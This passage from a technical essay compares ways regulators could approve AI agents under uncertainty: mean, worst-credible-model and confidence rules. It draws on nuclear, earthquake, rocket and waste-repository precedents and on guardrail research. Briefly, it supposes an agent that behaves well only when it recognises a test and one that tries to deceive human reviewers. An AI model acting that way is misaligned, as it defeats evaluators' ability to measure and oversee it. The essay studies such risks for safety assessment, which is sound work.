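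### Earthquakes and the choice of a percentile

Specialists in earthquake hazard have dealt with such wide ranges for decades. They estimate how often the ground under a plant will shake harder than a given level. The estimate depends on which faults are active, how large an earthquake each can produce and how quickly the shaking fades with distance. Each combination of hypotheses about these gives a different curve of frequency against strength. Experts weight the combinations, which turns the rival curves into a probability distribution.

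The dispute is over which curve an engineer should design for. The models roughly agree on moderate shaking because it happens often enough, but they diverge on very strong shaking, for which there are few or no records. If nine out of ten equally weighted models give a frequency of once in 10 million years for a certain level of shaking, and the tenth gives once in 100,000, the mean frequency is about once in 900,000 years. That is about 11 times the 85th percentile, which is still once in 10 million years.

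In *Probability and Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Abrahamson and Bommer (2005) objected to the mean, arguing that the weights express how much merit experts see in each model and are not true probabilities, so averaging with them does not produce a true probability. They suggested choosing a percentile that matches the confidence society wants. In *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) replied that a safety decision needs a single probability, and that the mean is the one that accounts for all the models.

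The objection about weights is serious, but it also applies to percentiles, because an analyst uses the same weights to calculate the 85th percentile. Percentiles are more stable, though. In the example, halving the outlier's weight or making its forecast a hundred times worse would not change the 85th percentile. This stability helps the engineer if the outlier is a careless guess, but it hides the main danger to the plant if the outlier is the only model that includes a real fault.

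### Nuclear waste and rockets

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered this choice with even less data when it regulated a proposed underground store for highly radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. In 2001 it set a limit of 15 millirem a year, lasting 10,000 years, on the radiation the store could give a hypothetical neighbour who drinks two litres of local well water a day. The NRC was to judge compliance by the mean of the projected doses.

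The rule did not make clear what that mean should average over. *Illustration of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Expected Dose* (Helton and Sallaberry, 2007) considers three possibilities: what might happen at the site, such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions; what scientists do not know about the site; or both. It concludes that the wording suggests both. Its method keeps the two separate until the last step. The analyst fixes a value for every unknown property of the site and averages the dose over the events that might happen. Repeating this with other values produces a range of averages, and the analyst compares the mean of those averages with the limit. The range shows how much that mean depends on what scientists do not know about the site.

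The EPA chose the mean because it considered it "reasonably conservative". High projections raise the mean, but it does not reflect only the extremes, as a 95th or 99th percentile would. The agency said the same of the median, which Helton and Sallaberry correct, since high values in the tail hardly affect a median. They also see a tension between the EPA's wish for regulators to fully understand the uncertainties and its decision to regulate by a mean, which hides them.

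In 2004 a federal court struck down the 10,000-year horizon because the National Academy of Sciences had advised looking as far ahead as the site's geology remains stable, or about a million years. For the period after 10,000 years, the EPA first proposed a limit of 350 millirem, which the NRC would compare with the median projected dose. The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), instead sets a limit of 100 millirem for that period and keeps the mean. The lower limit made the standard stricter, and using the mean instead of the median probably made it stricter still, since the projected doses are likely to be skewed upwards.

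Even so, the later limit is nearly seven times as high as the earlier one. The EPA noted that 100 millirem is a widely accepted limit for the public today. It also argued that high projected doses in the far future may partly reflect the uncertainty of the projections and so overstate the risk. A strict Bayesian would reject the second argument, because on that view a dose is likely if the available evidence makes it likely. In effect, the EPA used a measure that increases with ignorance but set a higher limit for the period when ignorance is greatest.

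Rocket launches have a more direct version of the rule. Under the launch-licensing regulations that the FAA adopted in 2020, the expected number of casualties among the general public may not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. To estimate this number, the operator multiplies the probability of each possible failure by the average number of people whom the debris would seriously injure or kill, then adds up the results. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty reaches the limit, and so does a 1 in a million chance of 100. With the nuclear committee's exponent of 1.2, the second would count about two and a half times as much as the first. A separate rule limits the risk to any one individual to 1 in a million, so an operator can't meet the overall limit by concentrating the danger on a few people.

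A new rocket has no flight record from which to estimate its failure probability. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the FAA requires the operator to account for the outcomes of other new vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. New rockets fail often, so the operator has to assume a high failure probability even if its engineers believe their design is better. A similar rule for AI would base each new agent's initial failure probability on the record of earlier new agents, not on its developer's confidence in it. Some researchers have proposed limits on expected harm for AI as well.

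### When one unlikely model decides the result

The outlying earthquake model illustrates a general problem, which is that a model almost nobody believes can determine the mean if it predicts a bad enough outcome. The agent in cases A and B passes the mean rule only if the assessors give the dangerous model less than 0.9% weight. If that model predicted a serious harm on every second task, they would have to give it a weight below about 1 in 5,600. The decision would then depend on whether a speculation about an AI system deserves a weight of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

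Defenders of the mean reply that the unlikely model should dominate the result if its weight reflects what the assessors believe. Imagine 100 different agents, each with the evidence of case B, that carry out 10,000 tasks each. On average, one of them will be dangerous and cause about 100 serious harms, while the other 99 together will cause about ten. A regulator who ignored the unlikely model would ignore ten-elevenths of the expected harm. If the assessors think the result is absurd, they can reconsider the 1% and give reasons for a lower figure. This dismisses the model more openly than choosing a percentile that happens to exclude it.

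The reply is convincing if the weights are genuine estimates of probability, but small weights often are not. An expert may give a model 1% just to avoid calling it impossible, without considering whether 0.01% would be closer. In case B, changing the weight from 1% to 0.01% lowers the mean from just over the limit to about a ninth of it. The defenders' advice to look again is sound, but looking again does not always produce better evidence.

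Regulators limit the problem with cut-offs. The EPA told the Yucca Mountain analysts to leave out any event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. The NRC's test for a reasonable alternative excludes models with little support. In 2026, the NRC also proposed generally exempting operators from analysing initiating events that happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The proposal responds to a presidential order that directs the NRC to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks".

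Cut-offs keep speculation from deciding the result, but they are hard to reconcile with expected value because they exclude rare events regardless of severity. If an event with a 1 in 20,000 chance would give the person living near Yucca Mountain 600,000 millirem in a year, it would add 30 millirem to the mean dose for that year. That is twice the limit for the first 10,000 years, but the analysts would still leave the event out. For an AI agent that could cause a regional blackout, a cut-off based on probability alone might exclude most of what the regulator is worried about.

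A better safeguard is to report how much each model contributes to the mean. If the agent fails because of one model with a small and poorly supported weight, the regulator can ask for evidence about that model before deciding, much as the NRC asks for more detail when a result is close to a threshold. This breakdown won't reveal a danger that nobody has thought of, because a model missing from the list adds nothing to the mean.

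## Limiting the worst credible model

The mean rule needs a weight for every model, but for a new kind of AI system the evidence may not support any particular weights. The worst-credible-model rule needs only a list of credible models. It stops the agent in both cases A and B, as long as the assessors still consider the dangerous model credible when its weight is 1%.

### When the evidence supports no weights

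The philosopher Isaac Levi argues that a person can refuse to name a probability because they see clearly that any single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). The main entry, *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), gives an example from Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Nobody has a good basis for saying how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

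Arbitrary weights can decide whether an agent passes. Suppose the assessors know only that the failure rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If they spread their weight evenly over the rates in that range, the mean is about 0.005, or 50 times the limit. They could equally well spread it over the average number of tasks per failure, which is between 100 and 100,000. The mean failure rate is then

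ln(1,000) ÷ 99,900 = 0.00007

and the agent passes. Both methods treat the assessors as ignorant of the same quantity, and the evidence favours neither. Climate scientists face the same choice when they describe ice in clouds, either by how fast it falls or by how long it stays up.

More testing usually reduces the influence of the initial weights, but not always. Suppose that under one model the agent is benign, and under another it is benign only when it recognises a test. Both models predict the same results on any test the agent recognises, so those tests cannot shift weight from one to the other, and the assessors end with the weights they assumed at the start. This is probably the best argument for the rule in AI safety, because the mean would look like a finding even though it depended on those assumed weights.

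### Upper and lower probabilities

The distributions that remain credible given the evidence form a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member has a complete set of probabilities. The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. If the committee consists of the benign and dangerous models, the lower probability of serious harm on a task is 0.00001 and the upper probability is 0.01. The worst-credible-model rule compares the upper probability with the limit. When new evidence arrives, each member updates its probabilities separately using Bayes' theorem.

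Mathematicians usually also require the set to be convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) requires this too. Including the averages doesn't change the upper probability, since an average can't exceed the highest value being averaged.

The members can also be different weightings of the same models. Suppose the evidence supports only a range of 1% to 10% for the dangerous model's weight. The upper probability is then the mean calculated with the 10% weight, about 0.001, and the agent fails by a factor of ten instead of 100. It would pass if every credible weighting gave the dangerous model less than 0.9%. This less strict version lets the assessors use what little they know about the weights.

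Limiting the worst credible model requires a rule for which models count as credible. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) use relative likelihood, as in the earlier work on classifiers. A model is included in the credible set if the probability it assigns to the observed data is at least α times the probability assigned by the best-fitting model. When α is 1, only the best-fitting model qualifies, and as α approaches 0, the set grows to include every candidate model.

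For an agent with no harms in n test tasks, the best-fitting failure rate is zero. A rate f gave those results a probability of (1 − f)ⁿ, so the highest credible rate is approximately

f = ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ n

| Harmless test tasks | Highest credible failure rate, α = 5% | Highest credible failure rate, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.069% |
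| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0069% |

With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and α at 5%, the agent must complete about 30,000 tasks without harm to pass. If the benign and dangerous models were the only candidates, about 300 would be enough. The test needs more because it must also exclude intermediate rates such as 1 in 1,000, which takes many more tasks than excluding 1 in 100.

Löhr and colleagues used credal sets in a simulation in which a program planned a car's route from recorded drives. Their method also has a separate setting that limits bad luck. A short route crossed three hazardous squares and ended in a crash on about 27% of drives, but had a better average reward than a safe detour. A program that used best estimates always took the short route. A second program, designed to avoid very bad outcomes, also took it as long as the records contained no crash, because its best estimate of the danger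 was then zero. The program with a credal set never crashed. A safe detour was always available in this simulation, so caution sacrificed little reward.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn recommends a related pair of measures for AI risk, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die with three hidden faces, the belief in a star is 1/6, because one face definitely has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two faces definitely lack one. The probability estimate of 1/3 lies in between. In this example, belief and plausibility equal the lower and upper probabilities, because the die could have as few as one star or as many as four.

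Lohn writes such an assessment as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The last formula leaves out ignorance, so very different assessments can give the same probability. Lohn's example is a 0.25 probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, estimated by a group of people concerned about the risk.

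| Assessment [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

An expert with the first assessment has all the relevant information and puts the probability of extinction at 0.25. An expert with the second knows almost nothing, but the little evidence available weighs against extinction by three to one, which also gives 0.25. If that expert instead divided the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability would be about 0.5. The 0.25 is therefore less robust in the second assessment than in the first.

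Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities can have the same belief. A sceptical group in the same study estimated a probability of 0.001. Both groups could have a belief of 0.0005 if the sceptics' assessment were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it.

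Lohn warns that when evidence conflicts, belief and plausibility may not be bounds on a probability. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses one suspect, a witness who is 75% reliable accuses another, and only one suspect can be guilty. If these figures were lower bounds, the first suspect would be at least 80% likely to be guilty and the second at least 75%, which is impossible. Dempster's rule, a popular way to combine such evidence, discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest. It gives the first suspect a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 0.625. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance and gives the same suspect a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.85. A regulator who set a limit on plausibility would therefore also have to specify how to combine the experts' evidence.

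### A bound on harm from an AI agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the worst-case idea to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. They look for an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory and one of the theories is correct. If the committee acts on the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't exceed that figure, whereas a majority vote could overrule the member who is right.

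Since some theories fit the evidence better than others, the guardrail also weights them. It starts with a list of theories, each of which gives a probability to every possible observation and to harm from any proposed action. Every theory has a prior weight, and the true one must be on the list with a weight above zero. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior weights, which are the weights after seeing the data:

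posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability the theory gave to the data

The simplest case is i.i.d. data, which means that the observations are independent and all come from the same source, like repeated rolls of one die. The true theory then eventually gets almost all the weight, because on average it gives the data a higher probability than any rival does. Suppose the agent's dangerous model is true. Each harmless task lowers the logarithm of that model's odds against the benign model by about 0.01, and each serious harm raises it by about 6.9. With one harm in 100 tasks, the average change per task is

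0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.01 × 6.9 = +0.059

The dangerous model may lose weight for a while, but in the long run it wins.

For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues call this theory cautious but plausible, and they prove that with enough data, the probability of harm it gives is at least as high as the true probability. This is because once the true theory has the most weight, the cautious theory can have an equal or higher product only if it gives an equal or higher probability of harm. In case B, the product is 0.0000099 for the benign model and 0.0001 for the dangerous one, so the guardrail uses the dangerous model's rate and blocks the agent. It does the same in case A. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a user can't tell when the guarantee begins.

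Data from a working agent are usually not i.i.d., because what the agent has learned affects what it does and sees next. The true theory might then never dominate, but Bengio and colleagues prove that its weight is unlikely to fall very far. For any small probability δ, the chance that the weight ever drops below δ times its starting value is at most δ. They compare the inverse of the weight to the price of a share that investors don't expect to rise. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, sell if it got there, and make a profit on average, which contradicts the assumption.

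The guardrail can therefore keep a credal set of theories that still have enough weight. A theory stays in the set if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the set

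Suppose the dangerous model starts with the 10% weight of case A, and the regulator accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails. The cut-off must then be just below 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. In case B the model has 1% weight, so it is still in the set. It drops out after about 310 harmless tasks, compared with the 250 needed to pass the mean rule. The bound still relies on weights, because the cut-off depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which the assessors have to guess.

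Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The average payout of each arm depended on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 possible patterns. The machine exploded if a single payout was too high, which made the most profitable arms the most dangerous. The agent could play up to 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

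The experiment gives no reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail to the mean, but the setting was unusually favourable to the mean. The researchers drew the hidden pattern at random with equal chances, and the agent started with equal weights on all the patterns, so its weights were exactly right. The worst-case rule is meant for situations where nobody knows the right weights. The experiment does show how much the guarantee can restrict the agent. With 1,024 equally likely patterns, a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off below 0.00005, and the guardrail blocked almost everything when the cut-off was that close to zero.

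### If the truth is not on the list

The most serious criticism of the bound is that it assumes the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list of two theories, one that makes heads too likely and one that makes heads too unlikely by the same amount. The weights keep switching forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

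With i.i.d. data, the weight concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall, but a theory can predict ordinary events very well and still be badly wrong about a rare catastrophe. Suppose the agent causes serious harm on half of all tasks that contain a certain rare instruction, and neither the benign nor the dangerous model includes this. On those tasks, the worst credible rate of 1 in 100 would be 50 times too low.

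In a July 2026 follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues make a more limited claim, judging safety by the posterior instead of the truth. They accept that the posterior can be wrong because of "misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior", and say their theorems don't settle whether it accounts for the relevant hazards. Their new guardrail also relies on the posterior's probability of harm, which averages over theories, so it is closer to the mean rule than to the earlier bound.

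*SafeCommit* (2026) lets an AI agent act only if the action is safe in every possible state of the world that the method has not excluded. If the true state is among those considered, the method wrongly excludes it with probability at most α. The bound on the probability of an unsafe action is then α + β, where β is the probability that the true state was never considered. Including β states the guarantee honestly, but β is a form of completeness uncertainty, and testing the agent in familiar situations gives little information about it.

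### Would anything pass?

A common objection is that the rule forbids everything, because for almost any powerful AI system, someone can describe a model that fits all the evidence and predicts disaster. Extreme ignorance can even make learning impossible. Suppose the credal set includes every weight on the dangerous model from 0% to 100%. Tests that reveal no harm lower each weight in between, but the set still runs from 0% to 100% because some weights started arbitrarily close to 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is general.

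The inertia disappears if the assessors exclude the extremes. If they allow starting weights of up to 99% on the dangerous model, about 930 harmless tasks bring every member's mean below the limit. The statistician Peter Walley, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, likewise held that starting from complete ignorance is too trivial to be useful, but that starting from something close to it can work.

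Besides testing, developers can help an agent pass by adding a safeguard that works under every credible model, which lowers the worst case directly. If human reviewers stop 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions, the dangerous model's rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the agent passes without anyone deciding how likely that model is. The reviewers must achieve that success rate even in the worst case, including when the agent tries to deceive them. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to build such safeguards, much as AI companies' rule-out triggers do.

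Despite these replies, wrongly stopping a good system can still do harm. Suppose the engineers who would otherwise do the agent's work cause serious harm on 1 task in 5,000. In case B the agent's mean rate is about half that, so stopping it nearly doubles the expected harm. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless. A regulator could also apply the worst-case test to both the agent and the alternative, but if both fail, the rule gives no way to choose between them.

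Judging decisions one at a time creates a similar difficulty. In another of Elga's examples, one bet on a coin of unknown bias loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet has a bad worst case, but together they guarantee a $5 profit. A regulator who applied the rule to each bet separately would reject both and miss that profit. The same could happen with two AI systems if each protects against the other's failures, so the regulator should assess them together.

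### Where credibility ends

The result can also depend heavily on the cut-off. In case B, the dangerous model has a weight of 1%, so the agent fails if the cut-off is 0.5% and passes if it is 2%. A small change in weight has a small effect under the mean rule, but under this rule it can change the worst credible rate by a factor of 1,000.

The jump is this large because there are only two models. When the credal set contains a continuous range of failure rates, the cut-off α matters much less, because the number of harmless tasks needed is proportional to ln(1 ÷ α). Lowering the cut-off 50-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, raises that number from about 30,000 to 69,000.

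The effect of a cut-off also depends on whether it applies to a model's weight or to its relative likelihood. If it applies to weight, an assessor can exclude a dangerous model of 1% weight by replacing it with 100 variants of 0.01% each, all below the 0.5% cut-off. A cut-off on relative likelihood prevents this, because each variant fits the data as well as the original. But it also keeps contrived models, such as one in which the agent behaves perfectly until a certain date and then fails at every task. No test before that date counts against such a model. A regulator who uses likelihood therefore also needs a rule for which models to consider, for example that each must describe a known mechanism of failure.

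### When learning widens the range

With a credal set, new information can increase uncertainty whatever it turns out to be, an effect called dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone paints over both sides of a fair coin and takes a claim about which an observer knows nothing. They write whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. Before seeing the result of a toss, the observer gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Then the coin lands with the claim facing up. It landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads is now the probability of the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would be just as wide if the denial had landed facing up.

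A safety test of unknown accuracy can have the same effect. Suppose exactly one of 20,000 components is faulty. A component chosen at random has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being faulty, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. An inspector then applies a test that might always be right, always be wrong or anything in between. If the component passes, the upper probability of a fault rises to 1, because the test may always be wrong and pass only the faulty component. If it fails, the upper probability also rises to 1, because the test may always be right. A regulator who follows the worst-credible-model rule would approve the component before the test and reject it afterwards, whatever the result, and so would prefer not to test it.

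Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, reply that this can happen only if the evidence leaves open some dependence between the two events. If the regulator knew that the test result had nothing to do with the fault, the probability would stay at 1 in 20,000. But the regulator has allowed for every possible connection, including a test that is always wrong. If the inspector can show that the test is right at least half the time, whether or not the component is faulty, a pass can no longer raise the upper probability above 1 in 20,000, though a failed test reasonably still can.

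The regulator can also avoid the problem by judging the whole plan in advance. If it plans to approve the component whatever the test shows, the chance of approving a faulty one is 1 in 20,000 however accurate the test is, so the plan meets the limit. But the regulator then has to keep to the plan even if the component fails the test, when it might be almost certainly faulty. For an AI system, it would be better to establish the test's accuracy first.

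## Limiting chance at a stated confidence

A regulator who wants neither to average over models nor to insist on the worst one can set two numbers instead. One is how often harm may occur, and the other is how sure the assessors must be that it occurs no more often than that. If f is the failure rate, ε (epsilon) the highest acceptable rate and δ (delta) the highest acceptable probability that the true rate is above it, the confidence rule is

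P(f ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε at 1 in 10,000 and δ at 5%, the AI agent fails in case A and passes in case B.

### Why use two numbers

Choosing ε means deciding how much harm is acceptable in return for the benefits, while choosing δ means deciding how strong the evidence has to be, as a legal standard of proof does. People can agree on one and disagree on the other, and keeping the numbers separate lets them see where they disagree.

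The two numbers also help a developer whose agent fails. If the agent's median failure rate is below ε, as in case A, more testing may be enough. If the median is above ε, more testing will probably confirm the problem, and the developer has to change the agent.

A limit on chance alone leaves open how large a safety margin should be, but the confidence rule determines it. If the assessors' weight follows a lognormal distribution, the agent passes at 95% confidence when

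median × exp(1.645σ) ≤ ε

With the backup pump's σ of 1.40, the median has to be at least ten times below the limit, and at least 26 times below it for 99% confidence. The required margin shrinks as testing reduces σ.

The assessors don't have to agree on how bad the dangerous model is, either. If some put its failure rate at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 1,000, their means in case B differ by a factor of more than five, and only the second group's mean is within the limit. Under the confidence rule both groups approve the agent, because they agree that the dangerous model has 1% weight and a rate above the limit. The rule is easier to apply because it ignores how far the rate exceeds the limit, but this is also its main weakness.

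### A waste repository in New Mexico

American regulators came close to such a rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a layer of salt 2,150 feet below the New Mexico desert. The US Department of Energy (DOE) buries tools, clothing and sludge there that were contaminated with plutonium and similar elements during nuclear weapons production. EPA certified in *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (1998) that the site would comply with its disposal rules, and it has to review that decision every five years.

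*CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments*, the EPA's 1998 review of the site's risk calculations, explains how the rules limit the amount of radioactive material that may escape over 10,000 years. For plutonium, the limit is 100 curies for every million curies of long-lived waste, or about 359 curies for the whole site. If several substances escape, analysts divide each amount by its own limit and add the results, so a total of 1 reaches the limit. The probability of a total above 1 must be less than 1 in 10, and the probability of a total above 10 must be less than 1 in 1,000.

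The main danger is that people who have forgotten the repository will drill into it while looking for oil or gas. To calculate the risk, DOE's analysts simulate 10,000 possible futures, each with its own random sequence of boreholes, and add up the releases in each. The share of futures whose total release exceeds a given size is the probability of exceeding that size. Plotting that probability against size gives a risk curve.

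The curve depends on 57 physical quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as how easily plutonium dissolves in the brine underground. DOE gives each quantity a probability distribution, draws one value from each distribution, and calculates a curve. It repeats this with new values until it has 300 curves. To cover each distribution evenly, the program divides it into 100 equally likely slices and draws one value from every slice. Each curve describes chance, and the differences between the curves show how much the result depends on ignorance.

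The calculation leaves out some ignorance. When EPA (1995) proposed the criteria for judging the site, it considered predicting human technology and behaviour over 10,000 years "fruitless" and chose to assume present conditions instead. The final criteria in the Federal Register (1996) set the future drilling rate equal to the local rate over the previous 100 years. The spread of the curves therefore doesn't reflect doubt about whether people will drill much more than they do now.

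### What the 95% refers to

The final criteria require at least 95% confidence that the mean curve meets both limits. This confidence concerns only the computed mean and does not require 95% of the curves to comply. Because the analysts draw the 57 values at random, a second batch of draws would give a slightly different mean. EPA wanted assurance that a compliant mean would still comply if DOE repeated the calculation. DOE therefore produces its curves in three batches of 100 and calculates an upper confidence limit from the differences between the batch means. With more computer runs, that limit moves closer to the mean, even if nobody has learned anything new about the salt.

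The site could comply even if most of the curves exceeded the permitted probability. Suppose 80% of them gave an 11% probability of exceeding the release limit, and the other 20% gave a probability of zero. The mean would be 8.8%, below the permitted 10%, and enough runs would establish this with 95% confidence.

A milder version of this has happened. DOE's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2014) reports that one of the 300 curves exceeded the first limit in a recalculation for the 2009 review. This was partly because a simplification made the model overestimate how much contaminated brine could reach the surface. The EPA examined the curve and concluded that it did not affect compliance, which depends on the mean. The site would also have passed a rule requiring 95% of the curves to comply, but it would have failed the worst-credible-model rule unless the EPA had dismissed that curve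 as not credible.

| Calculation | Release with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded (limit: 1) | Release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded (limit: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 recalculation | 0.09 (upper confidence limit 0.10) | 1.1 (upper confidence limit 1.77) |
| 2014 application | 0.037 (upper confidence limit 0.038) | 0.26 (upper confidence limit 0.38) |

These figures come from the mean curve. In the 2009 recalculation, the mean in the last column was higher than the 90th percentile of the curves, which was 1.0, probably because of the single outlying curve. The upper confidence limit was still less than a fifth of the permitted release, so the choice between a mean and a percentile made no practical difference.

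### Why the regulator chose the mean

EPA considered summarising the curves by their mean, their median or another percentile. It preferred the mean because nobody can know which curve describes the real repository, so it seemed wise to let all of them influence the result. It rejected the median for giving too little influence to curves with large releases. It also rejected percentiles at or below the 50th because they would not give enough confidence that the public was safe, and thought it would be "extremely difficult to justify any specific higher value".

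The last reason is weaker than the others, because nobody can derive the permitted 1 in 10 from first principles any more than they can derive the 95th percentile. The EPA itself proposed 95% confidence in the mean without deriving that figure, and invited comments on other levels. A better argument for the mean is the one from expected value, which the NRC had already used for its 1986 safety goals.

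The agency also asked for comments on a simpler method, in which the analysts would vary the unknown quantities and the boreholes together and produce a single curve. Apart from random error, this curve would be the same as the mean curve, because both average over chance and ignorance. The method would therefore have amounted to using the mean, although the agency thought it would avoid the choice between mean, median and percentile. Its real disadvantage, as the agency noted, is that it would be hard to see which unknown quantities had shaped the curve.

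EPA (1998) applies two other limits at the same site, on radiation doses and groundwater contamination, by requiring 95% confidence that both the mean and the median comply. The higher of the two decides the outcome, which is the mean when high values skew the results upwards and the median when low values skew them downwards.

The WIPP rule thus limits the mean, and its confidence requirement applies only to the calculation of that mean. A true confidence rule would instead require at least 95% of the same 300 curves to meet both limits.

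### How many runs, and how many tests

To show the full range of curves, the EPA also required DOE to calculate enough of them to have a 95% probability that the highest is above the 99th percentile of all the curves the method could produce. A randomly drawn curve has a 99% chance of being below that percentile, so n independent curves are all below it with probability 0.99ⁿ, which must be no more than 5%. *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments* gives the solution as 298, but the smallest n that meets the requirement is 299. DOE's 300 curves are enough.

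The same calculation gives how many test tasks an AI agent must complete without harm. If its failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the probability of no harm in n independent tasks would be 0.9999ⁿ.

| Claim to establish with 95% confidence | Condition | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| The highest run is above 95% of all possible results | 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 | 59 runs |
| The highest run is above 99% of all possible results | 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 | 299 runs |
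| The failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05 | 29,956 harmless tasks |

Nuclear engineers often run 59 simulations of how hot a reactor's fuel would get if the reactor lost its coolant. If the highest temperature is acceptable, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the possible results are acceptable too. This confidence applies only to the range of inputs that the engineers gave the computer. The 29,956 tasks test the real agent, so they can reveal failures that no one modeled.

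The number also doesn't depend on anyone's prior. Starting from case A, the agent passed the confidence rule after 75 harmless tasks because the assessors had assumed that only two failure rates were possible. The longer test needs no such assumption, because an agent with any failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would pass it less than 5% of the time.

This confidence describes the test, though, not a particular agent that has passed. Suppose developers submit 1,000 agents, of which 900 have failure rates just above the limit and 100 never cause harm. About 45 of the bad agents pass, along with all the good ones, so nearly a third of the approved agents are over the limit. To say how likely an approved agent is to be within the limit, the assessors need a prior. If they start with a uniform prior over failure rates from 0 to 1, they will be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 after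 29,955 harmless tasks, almost the same number as the test requires. Their mean estimate of the rate is then about 1 in 30,000, so the agent also passes the mean rule.

A test that allows no failures also stops many good agents. The benign agent causes serious harm in 1 of 100,000 tasks on average, so it has a 26% chance of causing at least one serious harm in a test of 29,956 tasks. A regulator can stop fewer good agents by allowing a few harms in a longer test.

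| Serious harms allowed | Tasks needed for 95% confidence | Chance that the benign agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

The regulator has to choose the row before the test begins. A developer who can keep retesting will eventually get a bad agent through. If ten slightly different versions of an agent each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

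Testers must also notice harm when it occurs. If they catch only half of the serious harms, they need about 60,000 tasks with no detected harm to establish the same limit. The tasks also have to be independent, since 30,000 variations on one request may provide little more evidence than a few hundred different requests. An AI developer can run many copies of an agent at once, so the number of tasks is less of an obstacle than it is for aircraft. Making the tests realistic and judging the results correctly are probably harder.

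### Earthquakes, new reactors and a mission to Saturn

Earthquake engineers combine the two numbers in a measure called "high confidence of low probability of failure", or HCLPF. It is the strength of shaking at which they are 95% confident that a component has no more than a 5% probability of failing. The 5% allows for chance, since two earthquakes with the same peak strength can shake a building differently, and the 95% allows for ignorance about how strong the component is.

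Engineers usually describe a component's capacity with a median and two spreads, β_R for chance and β_U for ignorance. Then

HCLPF = median × exp(−1.645 × (β_R + β_U))

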